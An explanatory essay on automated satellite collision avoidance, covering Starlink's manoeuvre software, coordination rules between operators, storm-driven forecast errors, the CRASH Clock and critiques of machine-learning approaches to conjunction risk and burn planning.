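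The July approach to the Chinese station may be the more serious example. If Starlink's software ordered the burn that McDowell detected, it moved a satellite near a crewed station while the station was also moving, and neither operator knew the other's plan. SpaceX's staff may instead have ordered the burn, with the same result, or it may have been an ordinary part of the descent. A log entry from 1 July 2021, together with the ephemeris SpaceX had published for that day, would distinguish these possibilities.

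The Aeolus case is the strongest argument for automation. Software on Starlink 44 would have removed the dependence on a pager during a holiday weekend, but it would have needed ESA's burn plan in a form it could use. In the Kinetica 1 case, better avoidance software would not have helped without earlier data.

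## What happens when many automated satellites react at once?

In October 2021, China's space station moved out of the way of a Starlink satellite that was manoeuvring continuously, and China complained that it did not know the satellite's strategy. Two automated fleets can have the same problem, because they settle their plans only hours before a burn, while most operators learn of each other's plans through military screening that runs every eight hours.

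### How two correct decisions can cancel out

Suppose satellites A and B belong to different operators and will reach a crossing of their orbits at the same moment, with B 100 metres above A. Both systems are set to keep a clearance of 500 metres and to climb when possible, because air drag will lower the satellites again. A's software has data only on B's old path, so it plans a climb of 600 metres, which would take A 500 metres above B. B's software has data only on A's old path, so it plans a climb of 400 metres, which would put B 500 metres above A. After both burns, A is 600 metres above its original height and B is 500 metres above A's original height, so the satellites have swapped places but are still 100 metres apart.

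It can be worse if the operators use different margins. When both satellites climb, the new gap is:

|h + a − b|

Here h is the original gap, and a and b are the clearances that the operators of A and B want. If a is 500 metres and b is 600, the new gap is zero and the satellites are on course to collide, although each program responded correctly to the data it had. If A had descended instead, the gap would have grown to 1,000 metres, and one of the two burns would have been unnecessary.

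A fixed rule on who moves solves this, provided the other satellite keeps to its published path. If A always gives way, it climbs 600 metres, B stays on its path, and they pass 500 metres apart. But Hejduk and colleagues warn that B might be planning a routine burn to hold its position at the same time, which could bring the satellites together again even though both operators had agreed that A would move.

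They call the conflict between two fleets that both plan at short notice "simply not resolvable" with the usual screening every eight hours. They also say a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. That comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not have maneuvered into Iridium 33's path.

### Who gives way

NASA and SpaceX have a fixed rule of this kind: SpaceX takes responsibility for every avoidance manoeuvre between the two fleets. NASA publishes its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then doesn't change them. That is enough time for routine screening, which can take up to 16 hours to return a result. The Space Generation Advisory Council's *Flight safety coordination with NASA assets* says that SpaceX signed the agreement on 7 January 2021, and suggests that it may contain the first traffic rules for low Earth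 orbit between a company and a national space agency. NASA announced the agreement on 18 March, SpaceNews reported.

Hejduk and colleagues consider the arrangement effective, but SpaceX has to make all the manoeuvres and NASA gives up the freedom to change course at short notice. They doubt that it would work among several large automated fleets. Ten operators would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair, and an operator that had promised to give way to all the others could have to make most of the manoeuvres.

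When another operator's satellite climbs or descends through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time. The passing satellite is responsible for moving well before the closest approach, and the Starlink satellite is responsible nearer the time. If the passing satellite's operator acts early and publishes the new path, the Starlink satellite's software can take that path into account and move the satellite only if the risk is still too high. If the passing satellite's burn fails, the Starlink satellite still has time to act. SpaceX adds that this way, neither operator has to be directly involved each time the other moves a satellite.

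The two satellites could still collide if A made a burn after B's turn had begun, so both operators need to keep to the handover time. SpaceX's July 2026 report doesn't give that time, which may differ between agreements. Dividing the time this way would have suited the 2021 encounter between OneWeb and Starlink satellites, in which OneWeb had to decide before Starlink's software was due to act.

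In practice, Starlink nearly always gives way. SpaceX says it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. Outside time-sharing agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. According to Space Intel Report, the figure for the second half of 2024 was fewer than 10. Giving way works well while the other satellites follow predictable paths, but it would be less reliable with a second fleet whose software also changed course at short notice.

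### A queue or a notice board

The engineers who prepared NASA's Starling experiment looked for a rule that many automated fleets could share. They first considered a queue in which each operator would submit its planned path to a common screening service. The service would accept the path only if it caused no high-risk conjunction with the paths already on file. Otherwise, the operator would have to plan again.

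The queue is simple and applies the same rule to everyone, but Hejduk and colleagues found that it would distribute the work badly. An operator that updated its forecasts often would keep going to the back of the queue, and one that delayed its updates could push the work onto others. During a solar storm, even an update with no planned burn might fail the test because the forecast had changed. The decision would then depend on who had submitted a file a few minutes earlier, when it should depend on which satellite could move more easily.

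A central authority could weigh such things if operators told it enough about their satellites. But operators would have to disclose commercial details and accept instructions from an authority that might be in another country, which the group did not think was realistic.

It chose a notice board where the screening service posts each serious conjunction. Each entry starts with the status "none", meaning nobody has taken responsibility. An operator can then mark it "claimed" and submit a new path that removes the risk, while the other operator is expected to stay on course. An operator can also mark it "refused", for example because its satellite has no thrusters, it has too little time left, or the risk is below its own threshold. The other operator then knows it has to act.

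Nobody can force an operator to claim a conjunction, but the agencies that license satellites could check the records afterwards to see who had repeatedly left the work to others. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness. If one satellite needs 24 hours to prepare a manoeuvre and the other needs only 12, the operator of the quicker satellite can wait until the other operator has to commit.

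### What Starling tested

NASA first planned to put Starling's four small satellites at 555 kilometres, among SpaceX's Starlink satellites. NASA's collision-avoidance specialists advised an orbit 10 kilometres higher, according to SpaceNews, but the two fleets were still close enough to test coordination between them. Newman told a small-satellite conference in 2024 that the fleets would risk a collision if they manoeuvred without screening their plans first.

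The engineers designed a service that would compare each new path with the latest paths of all participating satellites and return warnings in less than a minute. To get enough test cases without real danger, they planned to lower the manoeuvre threshold so that harmless encounters would count as serious. People would watch the software, could stop it at any time, and would handle any truly dangerous conjunction themselves. They planned to run the experiment for nine months from January 2024. An unsigned news page, ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*, indicates that the tests took place later, after a software update in early 2025.

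NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. NASA's account describes one manoeuvre and gives no figures for trials, failures or response times. ISS Tracker mentions manoeuvres in the plural but doesn't give a number.

The result shows that two automated fleets can exchange paths and agree on who moves in the easiest case, when one side volunteers. NASA reports no trial in which both sides wanted to move, both refused, or the side that had taken responsibility for moving then failed to carry out its burn. A second fleet of Starlink's size would test how well the notice board handles these cases.

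### What a solar storm does to every forecast at once

Agreements on which satellite moves work only if both operators can predict roughly where their satellites will be. A geomagnetic storm can make these predictions less accurate for every satellite in low orbit at the same time. The storm heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand, so satellites fly through denser air and lose height faster.

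Small errors in height quickly become large errors along the orbit. Suppose a storm makes a satellite at 550 kilometres lose 100 metres more height in a day than its operator forecast. It is then an average of 50 metres too low that day. A lower orbit is shorter and faster, so the satellite gains 3π × 50 metres, or about 470 metres, on each lap. After the day's 15 laps, it is about 7 kilometres ahead of its predicted position.

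The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in decades. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days. Most of these burns were to regain height lost to drag rather than to avoid collisions, and they made position forecasts even less reliable. Collision assessment was very difficult during the storm and for some time afterwards. In such conditions, errors in predicted positions can reach several kilometres.

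A storm like this affects fleets with different thresholds in opposite ways. With a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a combined uncertainty σ of five kilometres, the small-disc approximation gives a collision probability (Pc) of at most 2 in a million, even if the forecast shows a direct hit. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move its satellites for any encounter. Under Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million, a satellite would move for every object expected to pass within about 9.7 kilometres. When σ is 500 metres, that distance is 1.8 kilometres, so the storm would give the satellite nearly 30 times as many encounters to respond to.

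This example assumes equal uncertainty in every direction. In real storms, forecast errors lie mostly along the orbit, so the contrast would be weaker. Still, one fleet might hardly react while another moved for almost everything nearby, and those moves would make the first fleet's forecasts less accurate.

### One fault in thousands of satellites

When two working satellites approach each other, either can usually prevent a collision, provided they don't both fail at once. Suppose each satellite's avoidance system fails in one encounter out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in only one encounter in a million. If both satellites run the same software and a bug affects them in the same way, both fail in one encounter in 1,000, so the second satellite adds no protection even though each is as reliable as in the independent case.

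A large fleet has many such pairs, and a faulty software update could quickly reach all of them. SpaceX has not reported a failure of this kind. In its July 2026 report, it says there were "no extended system-wide outages" in the previous six months, which doesn't rule out short ones.

Shared services have already failed. Conjunction data messages (CDMs) have been interrupted for 9 to 24 hours at a time, and SpaceX had a 17-hour ground-service failure in late 2024. At the latest rate, Starlink satellites make about 800 avoidance manoeuvres in 17 hours.

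Such a gap would not necessarily endanger 800 satellites, because a Starlink satellite stores CDMs for much of the traffic around it and can keep avoiding those objects for a while. But it would miss late changes. In a late-2025 encounter that SpaceX cites in its announcement of Stargaze, the predicted miss distance fell from about 9,000 metres to about 60 metres when another operator's satellite manoeuvred without warning five hours before the closest approach. A Starlink satellite that relied on a single warning service could not have responded if a nine-hour outage of that service had begun just before the manoeuvre.

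SpaceX had backup warnings from LeoLabs in 2024, and it now has Stargaze as well. Smaller operators may have only one source of warnings. Operators are also starting to share new sources. Oktenli reports that in August 2026 the US Commerce Department's new traffic coordination service, TraCSS, had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, or about 70 per cent of all working spacecraft. A common service helps operators see each other's plans, but an interruption affects all of them at once. Operators need a second source that does not depend on the same sensors, computers or network.

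False data could be harder to notice than missing data. If someone falsified an ephemeris or a fault corrupted it, automated systems might avoid a nonexistent danger or ignore a real one. A shared service could pass the same error to every participant. SpaceX already receives ephemerides with physically impossible paths, which it links to unreliable thrusters and poor planning, not sabotage. Software can easily reject impossible paths, but it has to check against independent tracking to catch a false path that is plausible.

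### How long until a collision if all manoeuvres stopped?

Thiele and colleagues have tried to measure how much orbital safety depends on satellites continuing to manoeuvre. Their CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock gives the expected time until two tracked objects in low Earth orbit come close enough that they could collide, if all manoeuvres stop and nobody can control the satellites' orientation. The manoeuvres assumed to stop include the routine burns that hold satellites in position as well as those made to avoid collisions.

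The method treats objects in orbit like molecules in a gas. Thiele and colleagues divide low Earth orbit into shells one kilometre thick and use the US catalogue to work out how many objects each shell contains. For satellites in one shell, the number of possible collisions per second is:

½ · n² · A · v · V

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which a pass counts as a possible collision, v is the average relative speed and V is the volume of the shell. The factor of ½ prevents the formula from counting each pair twice. If the orbits point in random directions, v is four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 kilometres a second.

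Their example is a shell 30 kilometres thick at an altitude of around 550 kilometres, where most Starlink satellites were flying in June 2025. With n at 2 in 10 million, A at 300 square metres and V at about 18 billion cubic kilometres, the formula gives one possible collision every 11 days in that shell alone. The rate is proportional to the square of the density, so doubling the number of satellites in a shell would quadruple the number of possible collisions.

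The full calculation adds debris and rocket bodies and covers all of low Earth orbit. The table combines values from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026) with the latest value from Thiele and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the clock value, assuming collisions occur at random.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
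| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These are revised values. The first version gave 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025, according to scarcs.ca's *The CRASH Clock* (2025), and press articles such as Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported the lower number. The Outer Space Institute says that the values changed after feedback from the community but doesn't explain the change. Double counting may explain much of it. Correcting for this with a factor of ½ would nearly double the 2025 value, which depends mainly on encounters between satellites, and would affect the 2018 value less. The revised paper still contains one rate per second that is about twice the daily rate beside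 it when converted to the same units.

The result also depends heavily on how close a pass must be to count as a possible collision. The standard clock counts any pass within 10 metres between two satellites, or within five metres between a satellite and a piece of debris. Thiele and colleagues defend these distances by pointing out that a large Starlink satellite is about 29 metres long and could hit another at such a distance if both were tumbling. With distances about half as large, based on average satellite sizes, the clock's value for June 2025 is 23 days instead of 5.5. If the 23-day value has since fallen in the same proportion as the standard clock, it is now about ten days.

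Another objection is that satellites do not move randomly like molecules. Operators arrange their constellations so that satellites pass safely through the gaps between one another, and this order would not disappear immediately if the thrusters stopped. The researchers therefore simulated the actual orbits in the June 2025 catalogue. Two objects passed within 100 metres of each other about every 42 minutes, compared with the formula's estimate of every 60 minutes. The agreement is reassuring, but it comes from one simulation without air drag, and it doesn't test the formula at the ten-metre distances that matter for the clock. The clock also leaves out untracked debris, which would shorten the time to a collision of any kind.

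The clock's main limitation for assessing automated avoidance is that it is based on a far greater failure than the loss of avoidance software alone. If Starlink's manoeuvres prevent about six collisions a year, as a rough estimate suggests, stopping only those manoeuvres would lead to about one collision every two months. That is much longer than the clock's 2.5 days, probably because routine position-keeping would still hold the fleet's own satellites apart. A bug in the avoidance software would therefore leave engineers more time than the clock indicates, but a fault that disabled all control of the satellites might not.

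The May 2024 storm did not stop all manoeuvres either, since nearly half the satellites were firing their thrusters. Even if it had, the clock then stood at about 6.8 days, so the chance of a possible collision within three days would have been 36 per cent. With the clock at 2.5 days, it would be 70 per cent. The absence of a major collision in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that satellites would get through a worse storm today. The great storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense, and another storm came within days of it.

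### Can one manoeuvre set off a chain of others?

A satellite that avoids one object may move closer to another satellite, which then has to move too. Oktenli warns that fleets with rigid thresholds could keep invalidating each other's forecasts this way, but does not claim that a cascade is inevitable. A short version of this sequence already happens, because Starlink's software accepts burns that create another conjunction if it is more than 12 hours ahead.

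In *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that much longer chains occur within Starlink. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, analysed more than 14 billion entries from Starlink's published ephemerides between December 2022 and January 2024. They looked for satellites that had avoided an outside object and then drifted closer to a neighbour in their own fleet. If the neighbour later slowed and widened the gap, they counted this as a second avoidance manoeuvre and repeated the search from there.

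In June 2023, a Starlink satellite moved away from NASA's TROPICS-07 satellite, and the researchers traced a chain through 22 steps. In another case, they counted 27 extra manoeuvres after an encounter with one fragment from Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test. The longest chain had 41.

Their explanation resembles a traffic jam that starts when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. In their model, each satellite responds to a change in its neighbour's speed with a change H times as large. If H is 0.9, only a tenth of the original disturbance remains after 22 steps. If H is 1.1, the disturbance has grown eightfold. The model guarantees that disturbances die out in a fleet of any size only if:

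α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

Here α₁ measures how strongly a satellite reacts to its distance from the neighbour, α₂ how strongly it reacts to its own speed, and α₃ how strongly it reacts to the difference between their speeds. Chen and colleagues estimated these values from the ephemerides. For most of the period, α₁ was about a hundred times as large as the squares of the other two, so the condition was far from being met.

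One proposal is for each satellite to react to its neighbours on both sides, so that a disturbance spreads out and fades. In an emulation that replayed a year of Starlink's recorded encounters, this rule cut follow-on manoeuvres by about 80 per cent, but nobody has tested it in orbit.

The evidence for the chains is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Starlink satellites make frequent small burns to hold their positions, so a neighbour will often change speed soon after an avoidance manoeuvre for unrelated reasons. The method could easily count such a burn as the next link in a chain. SpaceX has not published its decision rule, but a Starlink satellite is known to return to its own assigned box. The model leaves this out, although returning to a fixed position should help to stop a disturbance from spreading.

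SpaceX's counts don't fit the theory well either. Chen and colleagues predict that manoeuvres will grow explosively even if the fleet stays the same size. But Starlink's half-yearly count hardly changed during 2023, and doubled again only after SpaceX lowered the threshold.

Even Chen and colleagues' figures imply that chains of manoeuvres end. They attribute 81.4 per cent of manoeuvres to chains, though they apply this figure to manoeuvres between Starlink satellites in one place and to all manoeuvres in another. If it holds for all manoeuvres, each one causes 0.814 others on average, and a typical chain ends after 1/(1 − 0.814), or about five, manoeuvres. Chains could continue indefinitely only if each manoeuvre caused at least one other on average. Chains of five would still waste a great deal of propellant, and the average of 0.814 could rise as orbits fill up.

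SpaceX could settle much of this by publishing how many manoeuvres its satellites make to avoid each other. No Starlink satellite is among the ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres in the company's latest report, but in a fleet of more than 10,000, no single satellite would be likely to make that list even if encounters within the fleet caused most of the manoeuvres.

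## Can machine learning make the decision better?

Starlink's published trigger is a fixed probability of collision (Pc), whether the Pc has been falling for days or has just jumped. A learned system could take such patterns into account. Researchers have tried using learned systems, on past warnings and in simulators, to predict how a risk will develop, decide when to move, and choose the burn.

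### Predicting how the risk will develop

Operators often have to start planning a manoeuvre while the Pc may still change a great deal. If software could predict the final Pc two days ahead, operators could prepare early for the dangerous encounters and ignore the others.

In autumn 2019, ESA held an open competition, the Collision Avoidance Challenge, to predict the collision probability (Pc) in the last conjunction data message (CDM) before a close approach. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes the data and the results. ESA's database contained 15,321 conjunctions from 2015 to 2019, with an average of 13 CDMs each. In the test cases, the last CDM arrived less than a day before closest approach, but entrants saw only the CDMs from at least two days before it, because ESA plans its manoeuvres at least that early.

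The correct answer was therefore a later estimate of the risk, not whether the objects collided. If the last Pc was wrong because a covariance was too small, a perfect entry would have reproduced the error.

Dangerous encounters are so rare in these data that it is hard to judge a model. Only 30 of the 15,321 conjunctions ended with a Pc of 1 in 10,000 or more. A program that labelled every conjunction "safe" would be right 99.8 per cent of the time and miss all 30.

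A useful model can have lower accuracy than a program that labels every conjunction safe. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conjunctions are dangerous. A model catches 19 of them and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 100. It makes about 101 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.0 per cent. The program misses all 20 dangerous conjunctions but makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent.

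ESA dealt with this in two ways. It counted a conjunction as high-risk if the final Pc was at least 1 in a million, which gave 515 cases instead of 30. It also used a measure called F2, which gives no credit for answering "safe" every time:

F2 = 5pq/(4p + q)

Here p is the share of alarms that are correct, and q is the share of high-risk events that the model catches. A perfect model scores 1, the program that labels every event "safe" scores 0, and the model in the example scores 0.48. F2 penalises a missed high-risk event more heavily than a false alarm.

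The competition also measured how far each predicted Pc was from the final one, but only for high-risk events. It measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the predicted Pc was wrong by a factor of ten, then squared and averaged them. The final score was this average divided by F2, so lower was better.

The organisers compared the entries with a simple rule that repeats the last known Pc.

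| Entry | Score (lower is better) | Average squared error | F2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known Pc | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| Winner | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Third place | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Only 12 of 97 teams beat the simple rule. The winner's score was 20 per cent better, but all of the gain came from more accurate Pc values for the high-risk events. The typical error in those values was a factor of 4.3, compared with about 5.2 for the simple rule. The winner was slightly worse than the simple rule at telling high-risk events from harmless ones.

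The winning entry also contained hardly any machine learning. The team first tried several standard methods, which did well on the training data but poorly on the test. It then studied the data and set thresholds by hand. If the last known Pc was between 5 in 100 million and 4 in 10 million, for example, the entry usually predicted 1 in 100,000.

Raising borderline cases like this helped because high-risk events made up 7 per cent of the test set, compared with less than 1 per cent of similar cases in the training set. Uriot and colleagues later tried the same thresholds on 505 random splits of the data, in which high-risk events had their natural share of about 2 per cent. The thresholds did 14 per cent worse on F2 than repeating the last Pc. The winner and some other teams also admitted to finding high-risk events in the test set by trial and error.

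The third-placed entry, by a single researcher, did use a neural network. It learned to recognise conjunctions whose Pc would rise from low to high, and it beat the simple rule on both measures. But the training data contained only 23 such cases.

Uriot and colleagues then ran a fairer test of machine learning. They trained 100 models on each of the 505 splits, using a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The models' average F2 was 0.607, against 0.600 for repeating the last Pc. The gain of 1.3 per cent is too consistent to be chance, so a model can learn something from past CDMs. They think that even a gain this small can matter when satellites cost millions.

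The models' errors are more worrying. All of the top ten teams missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events in the test set, in which the Pc jumped from very low to very high with no visible trend beforehand. Late jumps like these also contributed to many of Starlink's outages in 2024, so an early warning would have been most useful in these cases.

The missed events tended to have large uncertainties. Uriot and colleagues therefore suggest that a model should predict a range of possible Pc values instead of a single one. An operator who saw a wide range would at least know that a low Pc might not last.

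### A newer network with the same missing comparison

*Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model for a CDM-Based Conjunction Analysis Framework* (Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more modern network to the problem. It uses CDMs that TÜBİTAK UZAY, a Turkish space research institute, had received and analysed for 1,075 real conjunctions. One part of the network detects changes between consecutive CDMs, and the other, a transformer, identifies which CDMs in the series matter most. Language models also use transformers, but this one processes only conjunction data.

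The network predicts the collision probability in the next conjunction data message, so an operator typically gets about eight hours' notice. This could still help satellites with weak electric thrusters, which need to start their burns early.

In a test on 133 conjunctions, the network caught 13 of the 16 with a Pc of at least 1 in a million and raised five false alarms. Its accuracy was 94 per cent, but labelling every conjunction safe would have scored 88 per cent. With only 16 risky cases in the test, the true share that the network catches could be anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent.

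Tok and colleagues do not report how well the last known Pc would have served as a prediction in the same cases, so nobody can tell how much the network adds. That baseline was hard to beat two days ahead in ESA's competition, and it should be harder still to beat when the next CDM is only hours away.

Individual errors could also matter. For one conjunction, the network predicted a Pc of about 2 in 100,000, but the next CDM gave 1.2 in 10,000. Tok and colleagues consider such a prediction to be in the right risk range. However, an operator using NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have seen no need to act based on the prediction, but would have had to act based on the CDM.

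### Deciding when to move

Even with an accurate forecast, an operator would have to decide when to fire the thrusters. A burn changes how long each orbit takes, so with every orbit the satellite drifts farther from where it would otherwise have been. To shift a satellite five kilometres along its orbit, the operator has to change its speed by about 2 centimetres a second if the burn comes one day before the close approach. Three days before, a third of that is enough, but an early burn is more likely to be unnecessary.

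Ferrara and colleagues model this choice as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical penalty. What happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

In their model, the situation consists of the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its orbit, and whether the satellite has already moved. The software can wait or manoeuvre at each of up to 21 updates, about eight hours apart. The total cost is:

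η · fuel + (1 − η) · risk

The risk term is 1 if the final Pc is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. The weight on fuel, η, is normally 0.25.

Ferrara and colleagues built a simulator in which the miss distance and its uncertainty change between updates much as they did in ESA's competition data. They then trained a neural network on simulated conjunctions, making actions that led to low penalties more likely. They compared the network with a conventional policy of waiting until 24 hours before the encounter to decide.

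On ESA's historical conjunctions, the learned policy used an average of 3.1 grams of propellant per manoeuvre, compared with 4.7 for the conventional policy. But it used more in total, about 0.7 kilograms compared with 0.6, because it manoeuvred more often. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 230 manoeuvres for the learned policy and 130 for the conventional one.

The model leaves out other drawbacks of the extra manoeuvres, such as interruptions to the satellite's work. Ferrara and colleagues report that the learned policy controlled the collision risk at least as well as the conventional one, so an operator whose satellites can move easily might accept the extra manoeuvres.

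The learned policy did better on simulated conjunctions, cutting total consumption from about 1.1 kilograms to 0.7, but this test was less demanding because the policy had trained in the same simulator. The historical test is not fully independent either, because the simulator's behaviour was also based on ESA's data.

The model also ignores air drag. It assumes that the new path creates no other conjunction, that the satellite can stay away from its normal orbit for a long time, and that powerful chemical thrusters change its speed instantly. None of these simplifications fits a Starlink satellite, which has weak thrusters, many neighbours and a small assigned box to stay in.

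The policy's behaviour hardly changed while η, the weight on fuel use, was between 0 and 0.5. At higher values, it moved the satellite less often in dangerous encounters and more often in harmless ones. When η was 1, only fuel counted, so the policy never moved the satellite, which is the right answer to the problem as stated because staying put uses no fuel.

### Choosing the manoeuvre

A reward can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026) train a policy that decides whether to move the satellite and also steers it. The simulated satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. At each one-second step, the policy receives the satellite's position, speed and remaining fuel, and the positions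 of up to 100 pieces of debris. It then sets the thrust in three directions.

The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. It earned points for surviving and staying away from debris, and lost points for using fuel, making large burns and thrusting jerkily. The penalty for a collision was 1,000 points. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a few lucky or unlucky trials do not ruin what it has learned. The exercises became harder in three stages, with larger debris and more frequent collision courses.

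Luna and colleagues then tested the policy and four alternatives in 1,000 simulated encounters each.

| Policy | Collisions | Ran out of fuel or time | Average change of speed | Average fuel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 5 | 888 m/s | 254 kg |
| Simpler learned policy | 620 | 180 | 148 m/s | 46 kg |
| Rule-based controller | 793 | 0 | 438 m/s | 138 kg |
| Conventional burn planner | 725 | 0 | 12 m/s | 4 kg |
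| No manoeuvre | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published success rate of 97.5 per cent includes the five encounters in which the satellite ran out of fuel. Without them, it is 97 per cent.

The policy uses too much fuel for almost any real mission. The planned burn in SpaceX's sample file changes a satellite's speed by 0.3 metres a second, about a three-thousandth of the average change under this policy. A geostationary satellite needs roughly 50 metres a second a year to hold its position, so a single encounter would use nearly 18 years' worth of its position-keeping fuel.

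Luna and colleagues acknowledge that their reward put too much emphasis on avoiding collisions. They also argue that the policy's better performance makes up for the fuel it used, partly because its average reward was nearly five times that of the rule-based controller. This argument is weak because the scoring hardly counted fuel. In the evaluation, fuel penalties removed only about 0.15 per cent of the points the policy earned by keeping its distance.

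The test also differs from real operations in timing and data. If the satellite did nothing, the debris struck it after 64 seconds on average, whereas operators usually have days. The policy also knew every position exactly, so it needed no Pc and never had to decide whether to trust the prediction, which is the hardest part of the real decision.

The alternatives were weak too. The rule-based controller avoided no collisions until Luna and colleagues improved it, and even then it failed in four out of five encounters. None of the alternatives was a small burn made half an orbit or more before the encounter, which is what operators commonly use. Reinforcement learning clearly learned to avoid debris in this simulator, but the comparison gives little evidence about whether it would do better than the systems ESA or SpaceX use. Luna and colleagues plan to add measurement errors and stronger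 alternatives.

### What happens when conditions change

A learned system works best when new cases resemble its training data, but conditions in orbit change quickly. ESA's competition data end in 2019, when SpaceX had just begun to launch Starlink satellites, and contain nothing like the storm of May 2024 or today's traffic. Ferrara and colleagues were still using these data in 2025.

Such a pattern can become outdated. One of the winning team's thresholds classed a conjunction as low-risk if the secondary object was a satellite, because this improved the team's score on ESA's data. But the objects that now cause Starlink the most manoeuvres are satellites, so a system that had learned the old pattern could dismiss some of the encounters that need the most attention.

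Conditions also vary between satellites, which fly at different heights and meet different amounts of debris. Uriot and colleagues found that CDMs from different ESA missions had recognisably different characteristics as a result. A model trained on one mission's CDMs may therefore do poorly on another's.

Collecting more data doesn't fully solve the problem, because avoidance manoeuvres remove some of the most useful examples. Once a satellite has manoeuvred, later CDMs describe its new path and no longer show how the original risk would have developed. ESA therefore deleted all CDMs from before a manoeuvre, which left even fewer high-risk events in its database. SpaceX has far more conjunctions to learn from, but its Starlink satellites manoeuvre at such a low Pc that it would face the same problem on a larger scale.

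### How could anyone show that a learned policy is safe?

An engineer can tell from a fixed threshold what the software will do at any Pc. The neural network that Luna and colleagues trained has well over 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading them. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in spaceflight, lists verifying autonomous decisions as an open problem.

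Testing can provide some evidence, but showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of trials. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous encounters would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Luna and colleagues recorded 25 collisions in 1,000 trials.

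A simulator can run 30,000 trials, or even millions, but the result applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. If the simulator leaves out late jumps in the Pc, unannounced manoeuvres or storms, the trials do not show how the policy would handle them. Collisions between catalogued objects are too rare for real encounters to provide the missing evidence.

A more practical approach is to constrain a learned policy with fixed rules. The policy could propose an early burn, and conventional software would calculate the Pc for the new path against every catalogued object and reject the burn if any value was too high. If the policy proposed no burn, the software would still order one at the last moment it could work if the Pc exceeded a fixed threshold. A bad proposal could waste fuel, but it could not easily leave the satellite exposed to a known risk. Luna and colleagues intend to explore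 hybrids of this kind.

Such a guard relies on the same Pc as today's systems, so it would fail in the same way when the covariance is wrong or the data arrive late. If the learned policy runs on the satellite, the guard must run there too, and Luna and colleagues warn that satellite processors may struggle even with the policy alone.

### Have learned systems controlled real satellites?

There is much less evidence from orbit than the general talk of artificial intelligence in space suggests. Halliwell writes in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* that the US Air Force Research Laboratory has demonstrated a neural network that controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit without human involvement. Halliwell is a partner at a firm that invests in space companies, and the article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the satellite or give the date or results of the test.

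If the account is accurate, the test is an important step, but turning a satellite is a different task from avoiding a collision. Turning a satellite hardly changes its orbit, and conventional software can usually turn it back if something goes wrong. An avoidance burn changes the satellite's position for days afterwards, and other operators have to know about it.

Halliwell also says that operators are turning to "AI systems" that calculate collision risks and sometimes manoeuvre satellites without a person's approval. That description fits Starlink's fixed threshold and a neural network equally well. The article also cites Starlink's reported use of AI to route internet traffic between satellites, which is unrelated to avoiding collisions. It doesn't mention a language model controlling a spacecraft.

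Halliwell also cites NASA's Starling satellites. Their avoidance manoeuvre tested automation and coordination in flight, but NASA's account does not establish that the software had learned its decision rule from data.

### Where learning could help a fixed rule

The best argument for machine learning is that a CDM contains much more information than the Pc. The CDMs in ESA's database had 103 attributes, and a model can use many of them together. When Uriot and colleagues examined which attributes their models relied on, they found that the current Pc contributed 29 per cent of the improvement in the predictions. The factor by which the covariance would have to be scaled to produce the highest possible Pc contributed 23 per cent, and no other listed attribute contributed more than about 3 per cent.

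The second number measures dilution, so the models had largely learned an effect that was already known. Engineers can allow for dilution with a fixed rule, which would be much easier to check than a machine-learning model.

Fixed rules also make a satellite's behaviour easier for other operators to anticipate. In 2021, SpaceX could at least tell OneWeb its exact threshold. A learned policy might have no such threshold, and its behaviour could change each time its operator retrained it. If two operators both used learned policies, they would find it even harder to anticipate each other's manoeuvres.

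Nearly all of Starlink's reported outages involved late, wrong or missing data, so the decision rule does not seem to be the source of most known failures either. Better tracking would help both a fixed rule and a learned one.

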